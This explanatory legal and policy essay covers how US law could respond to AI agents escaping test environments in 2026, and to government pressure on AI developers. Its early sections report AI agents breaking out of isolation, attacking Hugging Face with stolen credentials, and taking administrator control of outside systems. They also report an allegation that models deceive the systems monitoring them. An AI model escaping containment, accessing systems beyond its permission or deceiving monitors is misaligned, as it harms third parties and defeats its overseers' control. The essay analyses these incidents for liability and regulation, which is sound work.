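In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models in an environment it believed was isolated from the internet. AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) running on the models escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved about 700 agents, according to California's complaint, as summarized in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July and said the agents had used stolen credentials, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After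 the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

Prosecutors would have little trouble showing that the agents entered protected computers without permission. If the agents took data, as seems likely, prosecutors would then need to prove only intent. The statute applies to people and organisations, so they could charge a company but not the software. Courts attribute to a company the intent of employees who act within their jobs and at least partly for its benefit, a principle the Supreme Court upheld in 1909 in a case about a railway's illegal rebates. Treating an AI agent as such an employee would be a large step, so prosecutors would have to find a person at OpenAI who intended the access.

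Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has given prosecutors one possible argument. He told Reuters in September that logs showed the systems in recent incidents were following instructions, not acting on their own, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). If OpenAI's staff told the agents to hack something, that would suggest the staff intended the hacking.

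Criminal law can transfer a guilty intent from one victim to another. For example, a man who shoots at one person and kills a bystander is guilty of murder. But a company may lawfully attack its own test system, so if the staff meant the agents to attack only a practice target, they had no guilty intent to transfer. Ferguson was talking about liability for harm, and his point works better in a civil case.

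Prosecutors could also argue that OpenAI was wilfully blind, which the Supreme Court defined in 2011 as believing there is a high probability that something is true and deliberately avoiding confirmation. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped before the attack, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. A criminal case might depend on whether OpenAI ignored the signs or missed them. If an engineer saw an alert, guessed what it meant and let the test continue, a jury might find that he intended what followed. If he missed it, he was careless at most, and Congress chose the word "intentionally" in 1986 to exclude careless and mistaken access. The act punishes people who recklessly damage a computer only if they accessed it intentionally.

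Anthropic has had similar accidents. It said in its filing for a stock-market listing that four models had reached real computer systems during tests, because an error with an outside partner left the test environment connected to the internet. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that one model took administrator control of another organisation's system and viewed somebody's personal data. A person who did that on purpose could go to prison, but on Anthropic's account nobody there committed a crime.

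The act does cover people who deliberately misuse an agent. Under general federal law, someone who wilfully causes a crime through an innocent go-between is as guilty as if he had committed it himself. An executive who told an agent to steal a rival's files could not argue in his defence that the software did it.

A prosecution over Hugging Face looks weak on the public evidence. Internal messages might change that, and prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges, which gives them until July 2031, well after Trump's term ends. The intent requirement also gives companies an unfortunate incentive not to monitor their agents closely, because monitoring creates a record of what their staff knew.

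Lying about an incident may be easier to prosecute than the incident itself. Knowingly making a material false statement to federal investigators is a crime, and so is deceiving investors. Anthropic's disclosures to investors about its escaped models therefore carry a legal risk that a blog post might not.

A conviction could cost a company little, since the standard maximum fine is $500,000 per felony, although a court can instead impose twice the gain or loss from the crime. A settlement would probably restrain a developer more. In a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file charges and later drop them if the company keeps its promises. The bank HSBC made such an agreement over money laundering in 2012, paying $1.9 billion and accepting an outside monitor for five years. A monitor at an AI developer could inspect test environments and report failures to the Justice Department, but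 few companies would accept one unless they feared that prosecutors could win at trial.

### What the FTC can order

The FTC does not have to prove intent. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them, even if the company believed what it said. The FTC could bring a case against a developer that falsely advertised that it tested its models under constant supervision.

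A practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A federal appeals court held in 2015 that lax computer security can be unfair. Because likely injury is enough, the FTC can act before anyone is hurt, so the test suits a badly isolated experiment better than hacking law does.

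The FTC would have difficulty acting against an unreleased model because it has no customers. In the Hugging Face case, the FTC could point to people with accounts or data on the attacked servers, who had no way to avoid the risk. An experiment that stayed inside OpenAI would be much harder to act against, however dangerous the model was. The FTC could still challenge misleading public statements about it, but a company that promises little about safety is harder to accuse of deception.

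The FTC can compel companies to give it information before it accuses them of anything. To investigate possible violations, it issues a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena. The recipient can ask the FTC to narrow or withdraw the demand, and the FTC has to go to court if the company refuses to answer. The agency can also order reports under section 6(b) of the FTC Act to study an industry. National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study* describes orders from October 2026 that gave nine companies 45 days to explain how they use personal data to set prices and pay.

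In January 2024 the FTC ordered OpenAI, Anthropic and three cloud companies to provide information about their investments and partnerships, according to *FTC opens investigation into Big Tech's partnerships with leading AI startups* (O'Brien, 2024). The agency published a staff report a year later, which shows how slowly such an inquiry can move.

Most FTC cases end in a consent order, in which the company accepts restrictions without admitting that it broke the law. The orders often last 20 years and require regular outside assessments. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of section 5, but breaking an order can cost over $50,000 per violation. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle claims that it had broken an earlier privacy order.

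An FTC order has to be specific. In 2018 an appeals court threw out one that required a medical laboratory, LabMD, to set up a reasonable data-security programme, because the company could not tell what it had to do. An order to train AI safely would probably fail for the same reason. The FTC would have to require particular measures, such as cutting test systems off from the internet, logging everything the AI agents do, and ending a test as soon as an agent gets out of the test system.

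In a few cases the FTC has made companies delete their models. It alleged that Everalbum, a photo-storage company, had misled customers about how it used their photos, and in 2021 the company agreed to destroy face-recognition models it had built with those photos. In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers agreed to delete algorithms built on data it had collected from children without their parents' permission. The FTC went further in 2023, when it banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years.

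Losing a frontier model would hurt a developer far more than the FTC's order hurt Everalbum. Training mixes all the data in the weights, so a company cannot simply remove one improper source's contribution. If the FTC required deletion, the developer might have to repeat months of training. But the agency would have to connect the misconduct to the model. Everalbum built its models from the disputed photos, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so the FTC would need evidence that OpenAI later trained a model on something the agents took. Even then, OpenAI could train a replacement on lawful data.

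Ferguson has also been wary of restricting AI tools merely because they could cause harm. As a commissioner in 2024, he dissented when the FTC barred Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool, from offering a feature that could produce fake customer reviews. In December 2025, with Ferguson as chairman, the commission cancelled the 20-year order, citing the administration's AI Action Plan. Later commissioners can therefore end an order long before it expires.

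### The FTC's investigation in 2026

The FTC started investigating AI companies in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The public learned about it on 30 September, one day after technology executives signed the White House Accord (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). An official told Reuters that the investigation covered the whole industry. It included OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an independent research group that both companies had used to analyse incidents with their agents.

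On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands, each more than 50 pages long, for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* says the investigation focuses on whether the companies took reasonable precautions against unpredictable behaviour by their systems, including unauthorized actions during tests.

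The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October, the day the company published its stock-market filing. A spokesperson told Axios that individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands, but would not say more. Curi (2026) wrote in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the administration's focus on Anthropic appeared to confirm the filing's warning that the company would face disproportionate scrutiny.

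That reading may be right, given the administration's earlier attempts to cut Anthropic off from government business and military suppliers, but this investigation offers little evidence for it. The FTC sent both companies their document demands on the same day. It has said nothing about OpenAI's executives, but it may still have made demands of them. By 4 November it had announced no formal action against either company and had set no date for the testimony, according to Infobae.

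An open investigation can still put pressure on a company. Anthropic told investors in a filing that the FTC's investigation could lead to significant costs and changes in the design of its models. It also disclosed that it had suspended some cybersecurity tests before release and paused higher-risk reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns by trial and error. Anthropic had strong reasons of its own to take these steps after its models escaped, so it would take better evidence to show that the FTC caused them.

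The investigation may also discourage companies from cooperating with outside researchers. METR examined incidents that the companies might have preferred to investigate privately. If such cooperation leads to a federal demand for documents, a cautious company lawyer may advise against it next time. The FTC has good reason to ask METR for evidence, but it could reduce this risk by saying that it does not suspect METR of wrongdoing.

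### California's lawsuit

California went further than the FTC on 16 November, when Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. He alleges that the company violated the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about the safety of its testing and letting its agents enter other organisations' systems. He also calls its unsafe development and testing a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms a whole community. OpenAI had told his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during tests, though IBTimes UK notes that these were self-reported incidents, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

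Bonta's theory partly conflicts with Ferguson's. According to the complaint, OpenAI's models "fail to follow instructions" and deceive the systems that monitor them, but Ferguson said the agents did what they were told. Each account could be true of different incidents, or both could be true of one incident in which an agent pursued its assigned task by forbidden means. California does not have to settle the question to win, because a developer can be at fault for losing control of its agents or for giving them reckless instructions.

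The state wants penalties of $2,500 from each of two named OpenAI entities for every violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once, that would come to

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

which is trivial for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if the court counted misleading statements to individual customers. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

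The most important request is for an injunction. *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) reports that the suit would force OpenAI to adopt monitoring and secure test environments. If Bonta gets this order, a state judge will supervise how a frontier developer tests unreleased models. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. It also said it had published detailed reports on the attack and strengthened its safeguards. The case could easily outlast several generations of models if OpenAI contests it.

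Most other state cases concern harm to people who use chatbots. Eight states sued OpenAI in October, arguing that ChatGPT harms children. Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation in April, accusing OpenAI of facilitating a mass shooting, and later sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. These cases might force OpenAI to change how ChatGPT answers vulnerable people, but they are less likely to affect how the company contains its experiments.

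### Is existing law enough?

The administration's case for relying on existing law is better than Trump made it sound with his jail story. Fraud and hacking laws apply to every company, whatever technology it uses, and a court must hear evidence before finding anyone liable. Lawmakers do not have to guess which models will be dangerous in three years. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Ferguson shares David Sacks's worry about regulatory capture and has warned of rules that create a "moat" against competitors. The response to Hugging Face somewhat supports relying on existing law, since federal and state officials used powers they already had to demand documents and go to court within a few months.

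Critics object that this approach works mostly after something has gone wrong. That is tolerable when an agent steals files, because the victim can change its passwords and sue for damages, but much less so if a model helps somebody release a dangerous virus. The possibility of punishment deters companies from taking risks they recognise, but developers often don't know a new model's risks until they test it.

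Existing law also leaves gaps before an accident occurs. Prosecutors have no general federal rule to enforce on how developers must isolate experiments. The FTC can try to use its unfairness power, but only if consumers are likely to suffer substantial harm. A company could train a much more dangerous model in a sealed building without breaking any of the laws in these cases. Some state laws now require developers to publish safety plans or have them audited, which gives officials commitments to enforce.

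Officials also decide whom to pursue. Anthropic warned investors in its IPO filing of "disproportionate regulatory action" over its views on AI safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Ferguson leads the FTC's investigation and is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, so he can request voluntary cooperation in one job and demand documents in the other. This does not prove that he will favour companies that please the White House. A rule that applied in advance to every developer would give him less discretion over whom to pursue.

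Trump has not ruled out such a rule. In the CBS interview he said, "I don't mind guardrails," and answered "Absolutely" when Douthat asked if he would work with Democrats on AI safety legislation. He added that he did not want to put the country in "a deep second position" behind China. Enforcing existing law against one company suits that aim, because its American rivals can continue the same work.

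## When are government threats unlawful?

An official may threaten an AI developer with a lawful penalty to make it obey the law, but the First Amendment forbids the same threat if the official makes it to punish or suppress speech. Lawyers call informal government pressure on a private party "jawboning" when official power backs it, openly or by implication. Much jawboning is legal, because officials are free to criticize a company and try to change its mind. David Sacks can accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, for example. But officials may not coerce a company into silence. Courts developed the distinction between persuasion and coercion in cases about paperbacks, classified advertisements and gun insurance.

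### Four cases on persuasion and coercion

The oldest of these cases is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island had set up a commission to protect young people from obscene publications. It could not ban books or prosecute anyone, but it sent wholesalers lists of "objectionable" titles, thanked them in advance for their cooperation, and reminded them that it had a duty to recommend prosecutions. One wholesaler, Max Silverstein & Sons, received at least 35 of these notices, and a police officer usually visited soon afterwards to ask what it had done about the listed books. The company pulled the books from shops and returned them to the publishers.

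Four publishers sued and won. Rhode Island argued that Silverstein had been free to ignore the notices, but the Court answered that people "do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats" of prosecution. The Court also objected that the commission listed books without a hearing and that nobody could ask a judge to review the list. The state's lawyer admitted that several of the books were not legally obscene.

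In 2015 Thomas Dart, the sheriff of the county that includes Chicago, tried something similar against Backpage, a classified advertising website with an adult section. He had already sued Craigslist over its adult advertisements and lost. This time he wrote to Visa and Mastercard, told them to "cease and desist" from allowing card payments for Backpage advertisements, and mentioned the federal money-laundering law. Within two days both had stopped card payments for the whole site, including its advertisements for flats and jobs. Posner (2015) wrote for a federal appeals court in *Backpage.com, LLC v. Dart* that the sheriff had violated the First Amendment.

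Dart could not have brought a money-laundering case himself, but hinting that federal prosecutors might was enough to make his threat unlawful. Likewise, Emil Michael, who has threatened developers with export controls, could not defend himself by saying that another department administers them. Posner added that a court can forbid a threat even if it turns out to be empty. Visa had sworn that it never felt threatened, but one of its employees had told a colleague that the sheriff's messages "could easily be taken for blackmail".

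The Supreme Court returned to the subject in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo ran New York's financial regulator. According to the NRA, she met executives of the insurer Lloyd's in February 2018, two weeks after a school shooting in Florida, and offered to overlook unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. Lloyd's agreed. The justices had to assume at that stage that the NRA's account was true, and they held unanimously that it described a violation of the First Amendment.

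Vullo had a stronger justification than the Rhode Island commission, because some of the NRA's insurance was illegal. The Court said she could pursue those violations, but not to punish the NRA's advocacy. It also held that an offer to overlook violations can be as coercive as a threat to prosecute them. An official who promised a developer an easier safety review if it stopped criticizing the White House would therefore face the same legal problem as one who threatened a harder review.

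Four weeks after *Vullo*, the Court made such cases harder to bring. Two states and five social media users claimed that federal officials had pressured platforms to remove posts. SCOTUSblog's *Murthy v. Missouri* records that they lost 6–3 because they lacked standing, the right to bring a case. Standing requires an injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. Justice Barrett found no "concrete link" between the restrictions and what officials had done, according to Howe's *Justices side with Biden over government's influence on social media content moderation*. The platforms had their own moderation policies, as Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) explains, and might have removed the posts anyway. The Court did not decide whether the officials had acted unlawfully.

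*Murthy* matters most for people who use AI models. If a chatbot stopped discussing a subject after a call from the White House, a user who sued would have to show that the call caused the change. That would be hard, because the developer might have retrained the model for its own reasons. The developer that received the call could show the connection much more easily.

### The same threat for two different reasons

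To tell coercion from persuasion, many lower courts consider the official's wording and tone, the official's power over the recipient, whether the recipient took the statement as a threat, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences. The Supreme Court called these four factors useful in *Vullo* but did not treat the list as complete. Justice Gorsuch stressed in a separate opinion that they are only "guideposts", as SCOTUSblog reported.

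Suppose a senior Commerce Department official phones a developer and tells it to withdraw its new model by five o'clock that day, or the department will send an "is informed" letter requiring a licence for every foreign user. In one version, he says he is calling because testers got past the model's safeguards and it produced working attack code. In the other, he is calling because the chief executive criticized the administration's AI policy on television, and because the model's answers describe the president's tariffs as a mistake.

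Both calls are coercive under the four factors because the official phrased the demand as an order, his department can send the letter, the company believes he will do it, and he named the penalty. Only the second call is aimed at speech, so the developer could win that case even if the export control would have been lawful if imposed for another reason. In the first, it would have to argue that export law does not authorize the letter or that the government denied it a fair hearing.

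Few officials would be so candid, and most real cases mix the two versions. For example, the safeguards may have failed, but the official acted only because he was angry about the interview. A company that says the government punished it for speaking must then prove retaliation. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the test that the D.C. Circuit used in September. The company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government did something seriously harmful to it, and that the government did so because of the speech.

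Anthropic proved the first two and lost on the third. The majority noted that the Pentagon had awarded the company a contract after years of its public advocacy and had kept negotiating after Dario Amodei's January essay. The judges gave little weight to Pete Hegseth's complaint about "sanctimonious rhetoric" in the post announcing the ban. Judge Lin, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, had drawn the opposite conclusion about motive from much the same events, so lawyers can offer a developer little assurance about how a court would rule.

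The best evidence of motive is often how officials treated others who did the same thing. According to the NRA, the New York State Bar Association offered its members similar insurance, and Vullo took no action against it. If the official in the example put controls on the critic's model but ignored the same flaw in a friendlier company's model, a judge would have good reason to doubt his explanation. The government can still win by proving that it would have acted anyway, a defence the Supreme Court recognized in 1977 in the case of a teacher who lost his job after phoning a radio station. A serious safeguard failure would make that much easier to prove.

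### Does the First Amendment protect a model?

The chief executive's interview is plainly protected speech. Protection for the model's answer about tariffs is much less certain, because the Supreme Court has not decided whether the First Amendment covers training a model or the answers it produces.

FIRE, a free-speech organisation, makes the case for protection in its *Brief of Amici Curiae in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), which the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Cato Institute joined. The groups argue that people at Anthropic chose Claude's values, wrote them down in a published "constitution" and trained the model to follow them. They conclude that an official who orders the company to change what Claude will discuss or refuse is ordering those people to change their message. They rely on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated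 a social media platform's selection and arrangement of posts as expression.

The obvious objection is that nobody at Anthropic writes or reads an answer before the user gets it. Justice Barrett raised a version of this problem in *Moody* when she asked whether a person has made an expressive choice at all if a platform leaves decisions about posts to an AI tool. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that the output of a Character.AI chatbot was speech.

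Courts might sensibly protect some training choices and not others. Training a model to discuss abortion neutrally is much like a newspaper's editorial decision, while training it to refuse help with nerve gas is closer to fitting a guard on a machine. Users may also have rights. In 1965 the Supreme Court relied on readers' right to receive material when it struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. That argument is promising for AI because it does not require finding a human author for each answer.

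If the First Amendment doesn't protect a model's answers, an official could target its opinions about tariffs, and only the export statute would limit the official. If it does protect them, the developer gains a constitutional argument even in the safeguards case, but might well lose. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving expert advice to designated terrorist groups, although the ban restricted speech and the advice concerned peaceful activities. A narrow control on attack code would also have a good chance of surviving. A worldwide ban on a general-purpose model would be harder to defend, because nearly all the answers it blocked would be harmless.

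### What stands between a developer and a judge

A developer that receives a direct threat can usually show standing, but this is harder when the threat is vague and aimed at the whole industry. Michael named no company in October when he spoke of labs that do not cooperate, so a developer that sued over the interview would struggle to show that it faced a real and immediate sanction. A threatened developer's customers and suppliers may also have standing if they lose business. The publishers in *Bantam Books* could sue even though the commission had written only to wholesalers, partly because a wholesaler that loses a few titles has little reason to go to court.

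Companies normally challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. They must wait for a final decision, meaning one that the agency has finished making and that has legal consequences. A phone call seldom meets that test, though an "is informed" letter probably would. But ECRA, the export control statute, exempts the Commerce Department's export decisions from the act's judicial review provisions. A developer therefore cannot ask a judge to set aside an export letter merely because officials ignored the evidence or gave no sensible explanation. Anthropic succeeded in California with that kind of argument against the Pentagon's designation.

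The export statute leaves companies two ways to challenge the government in court. They can bring constitutional claims, since the Supreme Court has required Congress to be very clear before it bars courts from hearing them. They can also claim that an official exceeded the powers Congress gave him, but they have to show an obvious violation. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, made this second kind of claim after the Commerce Department restricted American exports to it over alleged forced labour, and in 2022 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the restriction. The need to show an obvious violation would have mattered in June, because the legal basis for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic was doubtful, and a doubtful reading of a statute can survive such a challenge.

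Judges also defer to the executive on national security. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the court required only a reasonable decision from the Pentagon and said ambiguities in the law should be read in the government's favour. The Pentagon had also skipped steps that the statute requires before an exclusion. The court called this a harmless error, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Judge Lin was much less forgiving of a similar omission, holding that the government had shown no urgency that could justify acting before Anthropic had a chance to respond.

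The government can also withdraw an order before a judge rules on it and then argue that the case is moot, meaning there is nothing left to decide, but this does not always work. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously let a man continue his lawsuit over the No Fly List, although the FBI had taken him off it years earlier, because the government had not shown that it would never put him back for the same reasons. Anthropic could have made a similar argument against mootness after 30 June. Legion LegalTech, the customer that did sue over the export controls, dropped its case once it had the model back, so no judge considered that argument.

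A developer with a good case might still decide not to sue, because it needs the government's goodwill for export licences, safety tests and contracts, and because a lawsuit may last longer than the sanction. Anthropic sued the Pentagon on 9 March and won a preliminary injunction 17 days later, which is fast for a federal court. At that pace, a developer that sued on the day of Lutnick's letter would have won an injunction on 29 June, one day before he lifted the last controls. The intermediaries that officials often pressure have even less reason to fight. Backpage's total revenue in 2014 was $135 million, while Visa and Mastercard together took in more than $22 billion, so dropping the website cost them almost nothing.

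### Is there really no recourse?

The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, thinks these weaknesses invite abuse. It argues that AI companies have taken on more and more duties in 2026 while nobody has defined what the government owes them in return. No rule sets out when a company has failed to cooperate or which agency decides, and officials don't have to publish their reasons. A president could call a model dangerous when he really objected to it as "too woke". The institute also says that the Federal Trade Commission intends to act against companies if it considers ideological bias in a model to be a deceptive practice. If so, the second version of the phone call is plausible.

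This is a good argument for clearer rules, but the Cato Institute goes too far when it says there is "no recourse for appeal" and that a company cannot go to court because the executive does not disclose its reasons. Anthropic sued and won in California, with the help of a brief that Cato had signed. The government had to hand over its records, and it counted against the government that they contained so little. ECRA and the export regulations also set conditions for an "is informed" letter, though judges enforce them weakly.

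Cato's example, a president who punishes a company for its views, is the abuse that courts are best equipped to stop. A developer has much less recourse when officials make an honest mistake, such as misreading a test report and imposing export controls on a harmless model. Because the officials were not retaliating against its speech, the company could argue only that they plainly exceeded their powers or denied it a fair hearing. The fair-hearing claim would be weaker than it was against the Pentagon, because the Supreme Court has long held that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign countries. Damages are also hard to recover. An appeals court rejected the NRA's damages claim against Vullo in 2025 because it found that the law had not been clear enough in 2018, and the Supreme Court has ruled out damages suits against individual federal officials for retaliation over speech.

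The case for broad discretion is that nobody can list every dangerous capability in advance. If a newly released model turns out to help people hack into hospitals, officials can't spend a month taking public comments before they act, and publishing their reasons might show attackers how to do it. Courts have long accepted this kind of reasoning. In 1908 the Supreme Court upheld a Chicago ordinance that let health inspectors seize and destroy rotten food without a prior hearing, partly because the owner could sue afterwards if the food had been sound.

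A developer that received a mistaken export letter would be much less likely to be compensated than the owner of the poultry. The emergency argument justifies acting before a hearing, but it doesn't justify withholding the reasons from the company for weeks, since officials could explain them in private or show them to a judge under seal. Federal courts already put a time limit on their own emergency orders. A restraining order issued without hearing the other side generally expires within 14 days unless the judge finds good cause to extend it. Under a similar limit, Lutnick's letter would have lapsed on 26 June unless he had given reasons for renewing it.

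## Do threats change what companies do?

Economists studied threats against companies in the 1990s, when governments were asking factories to cut pollution voluntarily and hinting at new laws if they did not. In *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), Segerson and Miceli showed that companies will generally agree to cut more pollution as a law becomes more likely. They also published a journal article on these agreements, *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998).

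Segerson (1998), in *Mandatory vs. Voluntary Approaches to Food Safety*, sets out the choice of a single company. Let V be the cost of a safety measure if the company adopts it voluntarily, M the cost of meeting a legal requirement instead, and r the chance that the government imposes the requirement if the company does nothing. Leaving aside subsidies, customers and lawsuits, the company acts voluntarily if

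V ≤ r × M.

Complying with a law (M) usually costs a company at least as much as acting voluntarily (V), because a company that acts voluntarily can choose the cheapest method. If the law is certain to come, the company therefore has good reason to act before it passes.

The same condition works for a shutdown if M becomes the cost of being shut down. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $40 million, and a shutdown would cost it $20 million a day for 18 days, the length of the June controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. These figures are invented. The shutdown would cost $360 million, so the developer builds the safeguard if it puts the chance of a shutdown above

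40 ÷ 360 = 11.1%.

The developer complies at a 20% chance, when the expected loss is $72 million, but takes the risk at 5%, when it is $18 million. The threshold for complying falls to 10% if officials would also require the safeguard before letting the model back on the market, because refusing could then cost $400 million in all.

The chance of a shutdown also depends on whether officials notice the refusal. If they noticed one refusal in four and acted on 40% of those, the overall chance would be 10%, and the developer in the first version would refuse. The government could change the developer's decision by testing models more carefully, without making the sanction harsher.

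### When officials do not follow through

Companies judge whether a threat is serious partly by what happens to others that refuse to comply. Suppose a developer thinks officials are equally likely to be serious or bluffing. Serious officials would shut down 40% of the companies that refused, and bluffing officials would shut down none. The developer therefore estimates a 20% chance of being shut down if it refuses, and it complies. When a rival refuses and isn't shut down, the developer thinks a bluff is somewhat more likely and lowers its estimate to 15%. After a second company refuses without being shut down, the estimate falls to 10.6%, just below the minimum risk that would make the developer comply, so it stops complying.

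A threat loses force in this way when companies can see that somebody refused to comply and went unpunished, but not if everybody complies and officials never have to carry it out.

Officials are less likely to carry out a sanction that also hurts the government. Suppose they threaten to shut down a model unless its developer adds a safeguard they value at $150 million, but a shutdown would cost the government $200 million because its own agencies use the model to find flaws in their software. Even if the shutdown got them the safeguard, the government would be $50 million worse off, and a developer that knows this may refuse, expecting them to back down. Officials might still carry out the threat so that other developers take the next one seriously. If one of those developers then added a safeguard of equal value, the government would come out $100 million ahead.

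Something like this may have happened in June, when Lutnick let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again before he released Fable 5. Mythos 5 was the riskier of the two, but its users included organisations that defend computer networks, so withholding it from them also harmed national security.

Developers can also try to make a sanction less likely. In *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats*, the chance of a new law depends on a contest between environmental and industry lobbyists. In the shutdown example, a developer that could lower the chance of a shutdown from 20% to 8% with $10 million of lobbying would have a total expected cost of $38.8 million, slightly less than the price of the safeguard.

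Another weakness of threatening a whole industry with a law is that each company can hope its competitors will do enough to prevent it. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, found that some companies would still have an incentive to join a voluntary scheme while others benefited without joining. An export letter addressed to one developer avoids this problem, because a competitor's good behaviour won't release that developer from it.

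### Mild requests and severe sanctions

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that regulators do best when they start with persuasion and keep severe sanctions in reserve. They described enforcement as a pyramid. Most cases should end at the bottom, where officials talk to the company. If it will not cooperate, they send a warning, then seek civil penalties, then criminal ones, and finally suspend or revoke its licence. They move back down once the company starts to cooperate. The company listens to the mild request because it knows officials can impose harsher penalties later.

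Ayres and Braithwaite thought regulators needed intermediate penalties that they would plausibly use, as well as a severe sanction. A regulator that can only close a company down will hesitate to do so over a modest failing, and the company will know that.

The federal government has few milder remedies for frontier models. In June it had no ready way to fine Anthropic for a weak safeguard, or to order the company to fix one flaw within a week while the model stayed available. A developer might reasonably conclude that officials will tolerate small problems because their only quick remedy is drastic. It might also worry that officials will take its main product off the market over a small problem. Neither belief gives it a good reason to fix small problems promptly.

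### How companies kept their promises of 2023

The Biden administration relied mostly on mild requests. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. These included letting outsiders test their models for dangerous behaviour, protecting unreleased model weights from theft, and reporting publicly on what their models could do. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple in July 2024.

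*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the original wording of the commitments. For weight security, for example, the study looked for cybersecurity practices, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff could access the weights. A company received a point for each indicator if its public documents up to 31 December 2024 contained enough evidence.

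The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83% and Apple worst with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of large developers, all scored at least 60%. Weight security had by far the worst results, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the 16 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, got no points for it.

A company with a low score may still have kept its promise. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, and a company has good reason not to publish how it guards its weights, so the weight-security score is best read as a measure of how little outsiders could check. Some of the signatories also built few models of their own, so parts of the pledge barely applied to them.

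A high score does not show that the White House pledge changed anything either, because Wang and colleagues did not measure what the companies would have done without it. FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* made the same point after the 2024 election. It did find some signs that the pledge had encouraged openness, since Google and Salesforce had published progress reports.

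The commitments are also a weak test of threats, because the White House attached no penalty to them and set up no system to monitor them. It did promise to "take decisive action to keep Americans safe", and the companies agreed to keep their commitments until regulations covered the same issues. A better test would be whether companies did less once the prospect of regulation receded. Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence 20 days before President Trump took office and revoked Biden's order on AI, so their scores cannot be used for this test.

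### The testing scheme of June 2026

Trump set up a voluntary scheme on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), and gave officials 60 days to design it. A developer would be able to ask the government whether a model under development was a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency would decide, using classified tests of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, which it would choose with officials. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days of access, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

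The tests for this designation concern hacking, so a model that is dangerous only because it helps people make biological weapons might not qualify. The order also says its section on the scheme does not authorize a mandatory licence for new models. But another section preserves every agency's existing legal powers. Lutnick used one of those powers against Anthropic ten days later, while the voluntary scheme was still unfinished.

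On 26 June, two weeks after Anthropic's models went offline, OpenAI announced a restricted release of its next model, GPT-5.6. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico, says that the administration pressed the company to limit the model to a small group of government-approved partners. No statute clearly required this, but OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a developer that refused. This is probably the best public evidence that the June controls changed another company's behaviour, though OpenAI may have planned a cautious release anyway.

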